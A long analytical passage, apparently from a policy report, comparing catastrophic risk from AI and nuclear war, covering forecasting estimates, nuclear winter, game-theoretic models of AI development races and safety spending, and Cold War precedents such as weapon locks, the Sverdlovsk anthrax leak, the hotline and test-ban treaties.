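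The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how later progress might have changed them. Participants were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with their earlier forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI. The experts' forecast went from 2% to 6%.

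Anyone who has become more confident since 2022 that such systems are coming should probably raise their estimate of AI risk too. If the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would reach about 9% and exceed their nuclear figure as well. But nuclear risk may also have risen since 2022, so this comparison is only rough.

When asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups of participants gave the largest share to AI. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters also divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks, and they gave the most to reducing nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total but saw AI as underfunded at the margin. Because a donor's next donation adds to what others already spend, even someone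 who thinks nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe could reasonably fund AI work first.

### How bad would a nuclear winter be?

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from nuclear war depend heavily on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. Explosions and fallout alone would probably leave many survivors, because a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and remote Pacific islands are unlikely targets.

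The tournament's forecasters disagreed widely about nuclear winter. Some thought that even an exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nobody has tested the models against a real nuclear exchange, so modellers have to judge how far soot from volcanoes is a guide to soot from burning cities. The results also vary with the number, type, location and season of the explosions. Some forecasters distrusted the research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control. That isn't a strong objection, because finding that nuclear war would cause global famine is itself a good reason to campaign.

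Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for human extinction from nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

Even a severe nuclear winter might not kill everyone. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have about an 11% chance of causing one, taking the original climate research at face value. In separate work on the collapse of civilisation, she considered a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity, leaving 800,000 people. If they lived in 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of all the groups dying out would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. The true figure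 could be a good deal higher, because the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent and a long winter would threaten all of them at once, but the example shows that even an enormous death toll can be far from extinction.

Ord gave a similar reason for his low figure. He said scientists know of no way that all-out nuclear war with existing arsenals could lead to human extinction, although he expected the arsenals to grow. One calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, puts the near-term risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. That is more than a million times lower than the superforecasters' figure spread evenly over the century. The calculation's author concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI instead.

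Accounting for nuclear winter therefore raises estimates of mass death more than estimates of extinction. The case for putting nuclear war first is reasonable if the main concern is the billions of people who might starve, but much weaker if the main concern is humanity's survival.

### Speed up AI, or risk nuclear war to stop it?

Two writers have used the comparison between nuclear war and AI to reach opposite conclusions. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that nuclear danger is a reason to build advanced AI faster:

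1. As long as large nuclear arsenals exist, an accident or a political failure will eventually lead to nuclear war.
2. Trade, prosperity and democracy have reduced the danger, but Russia and China have become more autocratic since the mid-2010s, which shows how fragile that progress is.
3. An AI more intelligent than any human could propose better political settlements, and it would have no national interest of its own.
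4. Therefore the safest course is to develop it as fast as possible.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, which requires the system to be aligned with humanity in general, though its most likely builders are companies and governments with their own interests. The author argues that conflict between human groups is the harder alignment problem, and that people already know it can kill them. But if it is that hard, rival governments would be unlikely to let a machine settle their disputes, especially one built by an enemy.

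The essay also cites the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. The author argues that if AI often destroyed the civilisations that built it, the AI would survive and spread between the stars, and astronomers might have seen signs of it. A nuclear war would leave nothing to see. But a civilisation whose AI served it well would presumably spread too, so the lack of signs counts just as much against the good outcome the author hopes for.

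The argument for haste also holds only if waiting carries a large nuclear risk. By the superforecasters' estimates, a ten-year delay would add about half a percentage point to the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and about 0.01 points to the chance of nuclear extinction. If extinction is the concern, ten more years of alignment research would only have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by more than 0.01 points to be worth the wait. The essay's author would reject those estimates, since he counts nuclear war among the most likely causes of death for someone his age in the Northern Hemisphere. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, a ten-year delay would carry an almost 10% chance of one, and haste would be much easier to defend.

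Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to stop large AI training runs. He reasoned that if anyone builds superhuman AI under conditions like the present ones, everyone on Earth will most likely die. A nuclear war would leave survivors, who could rebuild.

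Someone needs less confidence in that premise to agree with his ranking if they count future generations as well as people alive today. Suppose that a full nuclear exchange would kill three billion of the world's eight billion people. If only people alive today count, building the AI is worse than the exchange when its chance of killing everyone is above 37.5%. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above that. Ord's 20% is below it, even if losing control of the future meant that everyone died. If future generations also count, the threshold is much lower, because extinction would prevent nearly all of them from being born, while most could still be born after a nuclear war. Ord's figure would then be enough to support the ranking.

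Someone can accept the ranking without accepting Yudkowsky's policy, which also assumes that threats would stop the training runs. If a threat led to war instead, the warring governments might move their AI projects into secret military laboratories and continue them there.

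## In theory, does rivalry make developers spend less on safety?

Great-power rivalry could raise the danger from AI itself by making developers hurry. In most formal models of technology races, rivals take fewer precautions than they would alone, because precautions take time and each side fears losing. But in several of the same models, rivals can still take every precaution when the leading developer is far ahead, when precautions take little time or money, or when each side can watch the other and react. The models contain no observations of how real developers behave, so they are mainly useful for showing which facts an argument depends on.

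### Two teams, one of them ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work draws on. In it, several teams, which could be companies or countries, are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

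A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity here covers more than dislike, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it could be low simply because coming first brings little advantage.

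Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that one has a lead of d, meaning that its capability is higher by d. The leader's safety level then follows in five steps:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d.
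3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than d/e.
5. The leader can be as safe as d/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

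| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

To check the second row, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead. The follower could overtake by choosing 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

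Full safety therefore requires enmity no greater than the lead, but not zero enmity. A leader a full point ahead takes every precaution even at e = 1. Only the follower's enmity appears in the derivation, because the leader cuts corners to avoid being overtaken. If the United States were ahead, the relevant enmity would be how badly China's government wanted to avoid losing.

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. The earlier two-state game scored victory at 10, defeat at −10 and disaster at −90. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores give an enmity of 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 would be just enough for full safety. If defeat counted as −40, enmity would be 0.5. A government can detest its rival and still have low enmity in this sense, if it thinks disaster is far worse than defeat. In the model, convincing a government that disaster is far worse would have the same effect as a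 partial reconciliation.

The model assumes that a method for building safe AI already exists and causes a known delay, since any team can choose s = 1 if it accepts that delay. The model therefore applies to the adoption reading, in which rivals have such methods and decline to use them. It can't show whether rivalry stops researchers from finding the methods.

### More teams and more information

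Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. If μ is 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. If e is also 1 and all capabilities are known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous too. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth es. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The gain and the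 loss balance when s = μ/(en), so two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5.

The formulas for the three states of knowledge give the following chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has to weigh a cut in safety against the average chance that the cut will decide the race, which may be small. If it knows that the two are nearly level, it can see that even a small cut may decide the race. When enmity is 0.5, knowing every team's capability is still safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful with little risk of losing.

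Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This happens only when skill matters far more than cutting corners, and it gives little reason to want more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

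### Cheaper safety can replace lower enmity

The maximum capability, μ, also reflects the safety tax, which is how much precautions set a team back in the race. The tax is low when μ is large, because a team then gains little by skipping precautions. Halving the time that precautions take is equivalent to doubling μ.

When the teams know all capabilities or none, the chance of disaster depends on μ and e only through the ratio μ/e. Halving the safety tax therefore reduces the danger as much as halving enmity. For two teams that know each other's capabilities and start with μ = 1 and e = 1, either change lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. This counts against the claim that peace must come first, since on these assumptions researchers could reduce the danger as much by lowering the safety tax as diplomats could by reducing enmity.

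The equivalence depends on defining the score as capability minus safety, which Armstrong and colleagues did for simplicity. Real precautions may not trade off against speed so simply, but the direction of the effect seems fairly secure, since a developer is more likely to take a precaution that delays it by a week than one that delays it by a year.

A third option is to share the winnings through a windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues add to the model. Every firm promises to give a portion of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The follower then has less to gain by overtaking, because it would have to give away much of what it won and would benefit a little from the donations if it lost.

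Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety is only 0.2. Suppose also that the firms mind money going to good causes one-fifth as much as they mind disaster. If each firm pledges five-sixths of the prize to those causes, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader takes every precaution, even though the firms still compete and feel the same about one another.

This result concerns firms and may not carry over to states. Bova and colleagues assume the prize can be divided, which is reasonable for profits but much less so for military dominance. They also acknowledge that a winner could grow powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. Companies at least start out under a court's authority, but no court could enforce such a pledge against the United States or China.

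### Rivals that can react to each other

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that restriction by letting two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate g that is slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

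A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If we use these values and assume for simplicity that the disaster rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, two cutoffs determine what the firms do.

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing side by side instead of both keeping level with the threshold. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk and the firms can't sustain mutual restraint.

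The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1, which is the growth that a firm gives up by holding back while its rival races. If the disaster rate is above 1, holding back for a while is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms always to race. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone.)

Between the cutoffs, both racing and mutual restraint are possible. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a firm with a slight lead would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the firm race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms would do better by showing restraint.

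A threat can be enough to sustain that restraint. Each firm stays at the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever departs from it. The strategy requires each side to believe that the other will retaliate, which hostile rivals can do. Nuclear deterrence relies on similar reasoning.

Sharper rivalry helps in one respect. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm's progress hurts the other more, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Racing side by side becomes less profitable, so the firms can sustain restraint at a lower level of danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, greater harm from a rival's success always raises the risk.

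Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that its rival can't easily close, so restraint can collapse if the delay is long enough. Restraint can survive longer delays when racing is more dangerous. With the values above and a discount rate of 3 (how heavily the firms discount later profits), the longest delay it can survive is about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

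The two models therefore have opposite implications for secrecy. When teams choose only once, a team that knows its rival's position can see when a small cut in safety will win the race. When teams can respond to each other, they can use the same knowledge to catch and punish a rival that speeds up. Rivalry over AI lasts for years and involves many decisions, so the second model is probably the better guide, except in a final sprint when there is no time left to respond.

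Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For that to be true, governments would have to detect each other's progress about as reliably as the firms in the model do. The model also assumes that safety research moves at a fixed pace regardless of rivalry, so it can't be used to test whether rivalry slows that research.

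### Two states deciding whether to pause

Roussel and colleagues directly model states, such as the United States and China, that each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, and pausing, which carries none. The calculations depend on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, which the researchers set at 1.

When the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, their formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause is stable if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value, a state does better by pausing even while its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A less hostile relationship could let the loser keep a share, but so could a technology whose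 benefits spread quickly to other countries.

These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks that losing control could kill everyone. But a state that "pauses" in these formulas can still win the race, so in effect it continues with full precautions. If a mutual pause instead stopped development completely and left both states with nothing from AI, a state that broke it would get a safe win with probability 0.85 and a catastrophe with probability 0.15. The pause would then be stable only if a catastrophe were more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a safe win is good. A full moratorium is therefore much harder to sustain than the first threshold implies.

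A lead also has a different effect here. With a moderate lead (0.2 on their scale), the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times the benefit of a safe win. The weaker state joins the pause only if that ratio is above about 3.6. Between those figures the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader adjusts its safety by degrees and stays in front, so a careful leader always wins. Here the leader can only race or pause, so it can't give up just enough caution to stay ahead.

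*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about two states racing to build AI that can do all human cognitive work. In its model, the prospect of a larger catastrophe doesn't deter either state from deploying first, because both would suffer it no matter which one caused it.

Suppose a working system is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy, it is safe with probability 0.8, and a disaster would cost each state 1,000. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. The other gets no benefit but faces the same risk of disaster, so it can expect −200. Deploying first is therefore better by 70, and this would still be true if the disaster cost 2,000, because a state bears that cost whichever of them deploys first. States deploy at an expected loss across a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region", which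 widens as the disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike survives. If waiting were worth 0 instead of −200, neither state would choose an option worth −130, and a worse disaster would make both more cautious.

Tan's conclusion depends on comparing deploying first with only one alternative, letting the rival deploy first. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is far better than −130. Tan leaves this option out because he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will continue. This is the main difference from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which states can agree to stop. Which model fits better depends on whether governments still have a real chance to stop together, which can't be calculated from either model.

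The result also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. In Tan's model, safety improves as research continues, but his comparison holds the moment of deployment fixed. If a rival left to itself would spend longer on safety and deploy a system that was 90% safe, following would be worth −100, which is better than leading at −130, so the state would wait. If the state believed its rival's system would be only 70% safe, following would be worth −300, and it would have even more reason to go first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Two governments could both have this motive if each believed it was the more careful one.

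Sharing the prize would also help in Tan's model, but with the numbers above, a state would need to receive about 49% of the value of its rival's AI before the race stopped pushing either state to deploy sooner than would be best for both. Verification could help or hurt. A state can take its time if it has proof that its rival is years away, but proof that the rival is about to deploy could lead the state to launch an unsafe system first.

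### How much of the hurry would peace remove?

Developers would still have some reasons to hurry if they stopped competing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons for hurrying in a model of three competing American AI companies. The model covers the period from the arrival of AI that can automate machine learning programming to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, while the share used for safety research stays at 5%. Hurrying doesn't reduce that share, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

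A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly disaster rates. For the racing companies the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because profits are worth more if they arrive sooner.
- 0.5 points because a company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, with the rest falling on the other two. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
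- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize.

A common rule that sets one pace for all three companies would leave only the first part. The rule would count all of the danger, and the prize would go to one of the three whatever the pace. The results are very different:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
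| The same companies with no contest for the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Racing makes the period 51 months shorter than it would be under a common rule. Removing the contest restores 37 of those months. A 14-month shortfall and about six percentage points of risk remain because each company still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

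Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first had to count all the danger they created, risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. Averaging the two orders attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest. If the risk from racing were 25%, removing the contest would close 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%. In both cases, removing only the contest would leave six or seven percentage points of the gap.

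Gan didn't estimate these sizes from data. He took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. He then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that amount. The model therefore assumes that companies race this hard, and shows that impatience and the neglect of shared danger would be much too weak to explain it.

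Peace between the United States and China would remove none of the 7.5 points in this model, because the contest is commercial and all three competitors are in the same country. If the three players were states instead, and peace completely ended the contest between them, the period would still last 55 months rather than 69. States on friendly terms may still take risks that fall mostly on others, as they do with carbon emissions. Removing that part of the hurry would require a rule on speed or a way to make each state bear the full consequences of its risks, and peace alone would not provide either.

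One company's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. If a single company slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% only to 35%. Risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. With two companies racing instead of three, the period would last nearly 28 months and the risk would be 53%.

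If companies published every discovery about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn how far ahead a rival is without gaining its knowledge. Gan leaves out that publication would also give the discoveries to foreign competitors. A government worried about China would probably object for that reason, so international rivalry may hinder this remedy for commercial rivalry.

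### When safety research speeds up the race

If safety research lowers the safety tax or makes systems less dangerous, developers may respond by developing AI faster. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver speeds up because the car has better brakes.

Gan's model comes close to studying a falling safety tax, though none of these models is built for that. He makes each month of safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise the share of computing power spent on capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain, and between 26% and 34% when he tries larger improvements.

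Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies take the extra from serving customers and also put more into capability. Risk falls to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. In all these cases the research still makes the world safer on balance, but by less than it would if speed were fixed.

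The two-state game described earlier shows how the compensation could exceed the gain. When the chance of disaster is 20%, the two states may both hold off and score 0. If research reduces the chance to 5%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each can expect −4.5. Safer technology has made them worse off because the risk no longer deters them from racing. If they would have raced anyway, the same research improves their expected score from −18 to −4.5. Safety research therefore clearly helps states that are already racing hard, but it can hurt states that would otherwise have held off.

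Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the kind of safety research also matters. With the numbers used above, suppose the disaster rate beyond the safety threshold is 0.6, high enough for the firms to sustain restraint. If research lowers the rate to 0.4, below the cutoff of 0.5, restraint collapses. Now suppose the rate starts at 0.4, so the firms are racing, and research makes the threshold rise at 0.75 instead of 0.5. The cutoff falls to 0.25 and restraint becomes possible, because firms that keep to the safe pace give up less growth. Racing would also remain possible, so the firms would still need a way to settle on restraint.

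## What happened to safety in the arms races of the Cold War?

During the Cold War, new weapons frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, but the rivalry between them caused much of the danger. The United States kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after promising not to. While they were still enemies, the two countries also fitted locks to nuclear weapons, set up a direct line between their capitals and stopped testing bombs in the open air. In 1946 they discussed the much larger step of putting atomic energy under international control, but they failed to agree.

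### Bombers on alert

A nuclear weapon must work whenever its government orders its use and never go off otherwise. An air force that fears a surprise attack wants its bombs assembled, loaded and close to their crews, which each make an accident more likely. For much of the 1960s, the United States kept about a dozen B-52s in the air around the clock so that a Soviet strike on its airfields couldn't destroy all its bombers.

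Some of these aircraft crashed. On 24 January 1961 one broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. An American weapons engineer, Parker Jones, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. On 21 January 1968 another bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, killing one man. The ordinary explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

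The Thule bomber was there partly as a precaution against surprise attack, to report whether the base's early-warning radar was still standing. But if one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would in a Soviet attack, and started a war by mistake.

*The limits of safety*, Sagan's 1993 study of American nuclear accidents, describes false warnings during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that led pilots and radar operators to believe the United States was under nuclear attack. In another case, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his aircraft. Sagan found that cover-ups and political manoeuvring limited what anyone learned from such incidents.

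Tension also made ordinary mistakes more dangerous. On 27 October 1962, as 80,000 Hours recounts, an American U-2 spy plane on a mission to the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time. In a calmer month, the same error would probably have led only to a diplomatic protest.

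Rivalry clearly caused the alert flights, and therefore their crashes. But the United States ended the flights soon after the Thule crash, long before the Cold War was over. By then it had missiles in silos and on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so keeping armed bombers in the air added less to its security. In effect, the safety tax had fallen, which made the government more willing to end the flights.

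The end of the rivalry didn't solve the problem either. It allowed governments to reduce the readiness of their weapons but didn't make them do so. A review of *The Limits of Safety* explains that Sagan tested the theory that good design and management can prevent serious accidents even in dangerous work, such as flying from aircraft carriers, against the theory that accidents are rare but inevitable in any high-risk industry. Sagan thought the second theory fitted the nuclear record better, and he still considered the risk of a serious accident unacceptably high after the Cold War. Two decades later, in *On the Brink*, he was still objecting that no American policy required more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

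### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to 80,000 Hours, it did so to gain a military advantage.

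On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, by the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped the cases and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

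Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, which limited the deaths. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox and plague, and either might have spread well beyond the city after a similar leak.

The convention provided for no routine inspections, so the Soviet government could sign it and cheat at little risk. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet cheating is strong evidence for part of the adoption reading, because a great power secretly abandoned a safety rule to gain on its rival. But rivalry doesn't determine what a government will do, since the United States gave up the same weapons under the same pressure. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with a nuclear arsenal, so giving them up was a small sacrifice.

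According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, the leak happened because workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before production restarted. Workers at a civilian factory could make the same mistake. But rivalry explains why a city of over a million people had a weapons plant in it, and the secrecy around the plant kept doctors from learning what they were treating. The programme continued through the late 1980s, so quickly improving relations between Moscow and Washington were not enough to end it.

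### Locks on the bombs

The main American safeguard against unauthorised use was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1960 members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found foreign pilots in aircraft carrying American bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop them taking off. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe.

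No treaty required the locks, and they worked whether or not the Soviet Union had any. A bomb that a rogue officer can't set off is safer for everyone, including the enemy. The locks also suited a government in a rivalry, because they gave the president firmer control of the weapons without reducing their number or power. In the terms of the race models, the locks had a very small safety tax.

The armed forces resisted when safety measures required a larger sacrifice in military capability. American missile submarines carried no coded locks during the Cold War, because the navy feared that an attack might cut a submarine off from anyone who could send the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. In the 1980s the navy also gave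 a new submarine warhead an explosive that was more likely to go off in an accident, because the safer explosive was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

### Helping an enemy to be safe

The United States also had an interest in Soviet safety, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share safety technology with rivals. Sharing is risky because the details of a weapon's lock may reveal how the warhead works or how to disable it, and the country receiving help may suspect that the lock contains a hidden way for its rival to switch the weapon off.

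In Ding's Soviet case, the sharing took place in the early 1960s, some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. American officials let Soviet counterparts know that the locks existed and what they were for. John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls. It's hard to tell how much the American hints contributed, because a government worried about losing control of its officers already had reason to want locks.

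*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and civil nuclear safety that was eager to learn from the United States, which was well ahead. But when Chinese specialists sought help with locks for warheads in the 1990s, the United States refused. Contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese spying. After 2001, the United States paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites, but withheld its own warhead locks. Cooperation with Russia had gone better in the 1990s, when American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads.

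Ding attributes this to a change in the technology. The early locks were simple enough that a competent engineer who knew the general idea could design one. By the 1990s they were built deep into the warhead, so sharing them exposed far more of the weapon and required long, practical cooperation between specialists who trusted each other. American scientists had built that trust with Russian colleagues through years of visits, but their contacts with Chinese colleagues were newer and more fragile.

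Ding's explanation fits the cases, but politics is a simpler one and might account for much of the difference between Russia and China. In the 1990s Russia was hardly an enemy, while American suspicion of China was growing. The Soviet case is harder to explain by politics, because the sharing happened at the height of the hostility. If Ding is right, enemies can share a safety method that works from a published description, but they need friendlier relations to share one that has to be taught inside a rival's laboratory.

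Civil nuclear security followed a similar course more recently. China and the United States opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official work, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### The hotline and the treaties

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. Without giving up any weapons, each side gained a way to explain an accident before the other responded to it. The incident channel for AI that the United States and China announced in 2026 has a similar purpose.

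In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had been reaching food and milk. But the superpowers kept testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

The treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Other countries could detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere from outside the Soviet Union, but at the time they couldn't reliably tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban would have needed inspections on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, the Soviets offered three at most, and the two sides dropped underground tests from the treaty.

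Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament by the states that had them. The superpowers could cooperate on it fairly easily because neither wanted more nuclear states and the treaty didn't limit their own arsenals. In 1963 Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because many governments had their own reasons not to build the bomb, including American promises to defend them.

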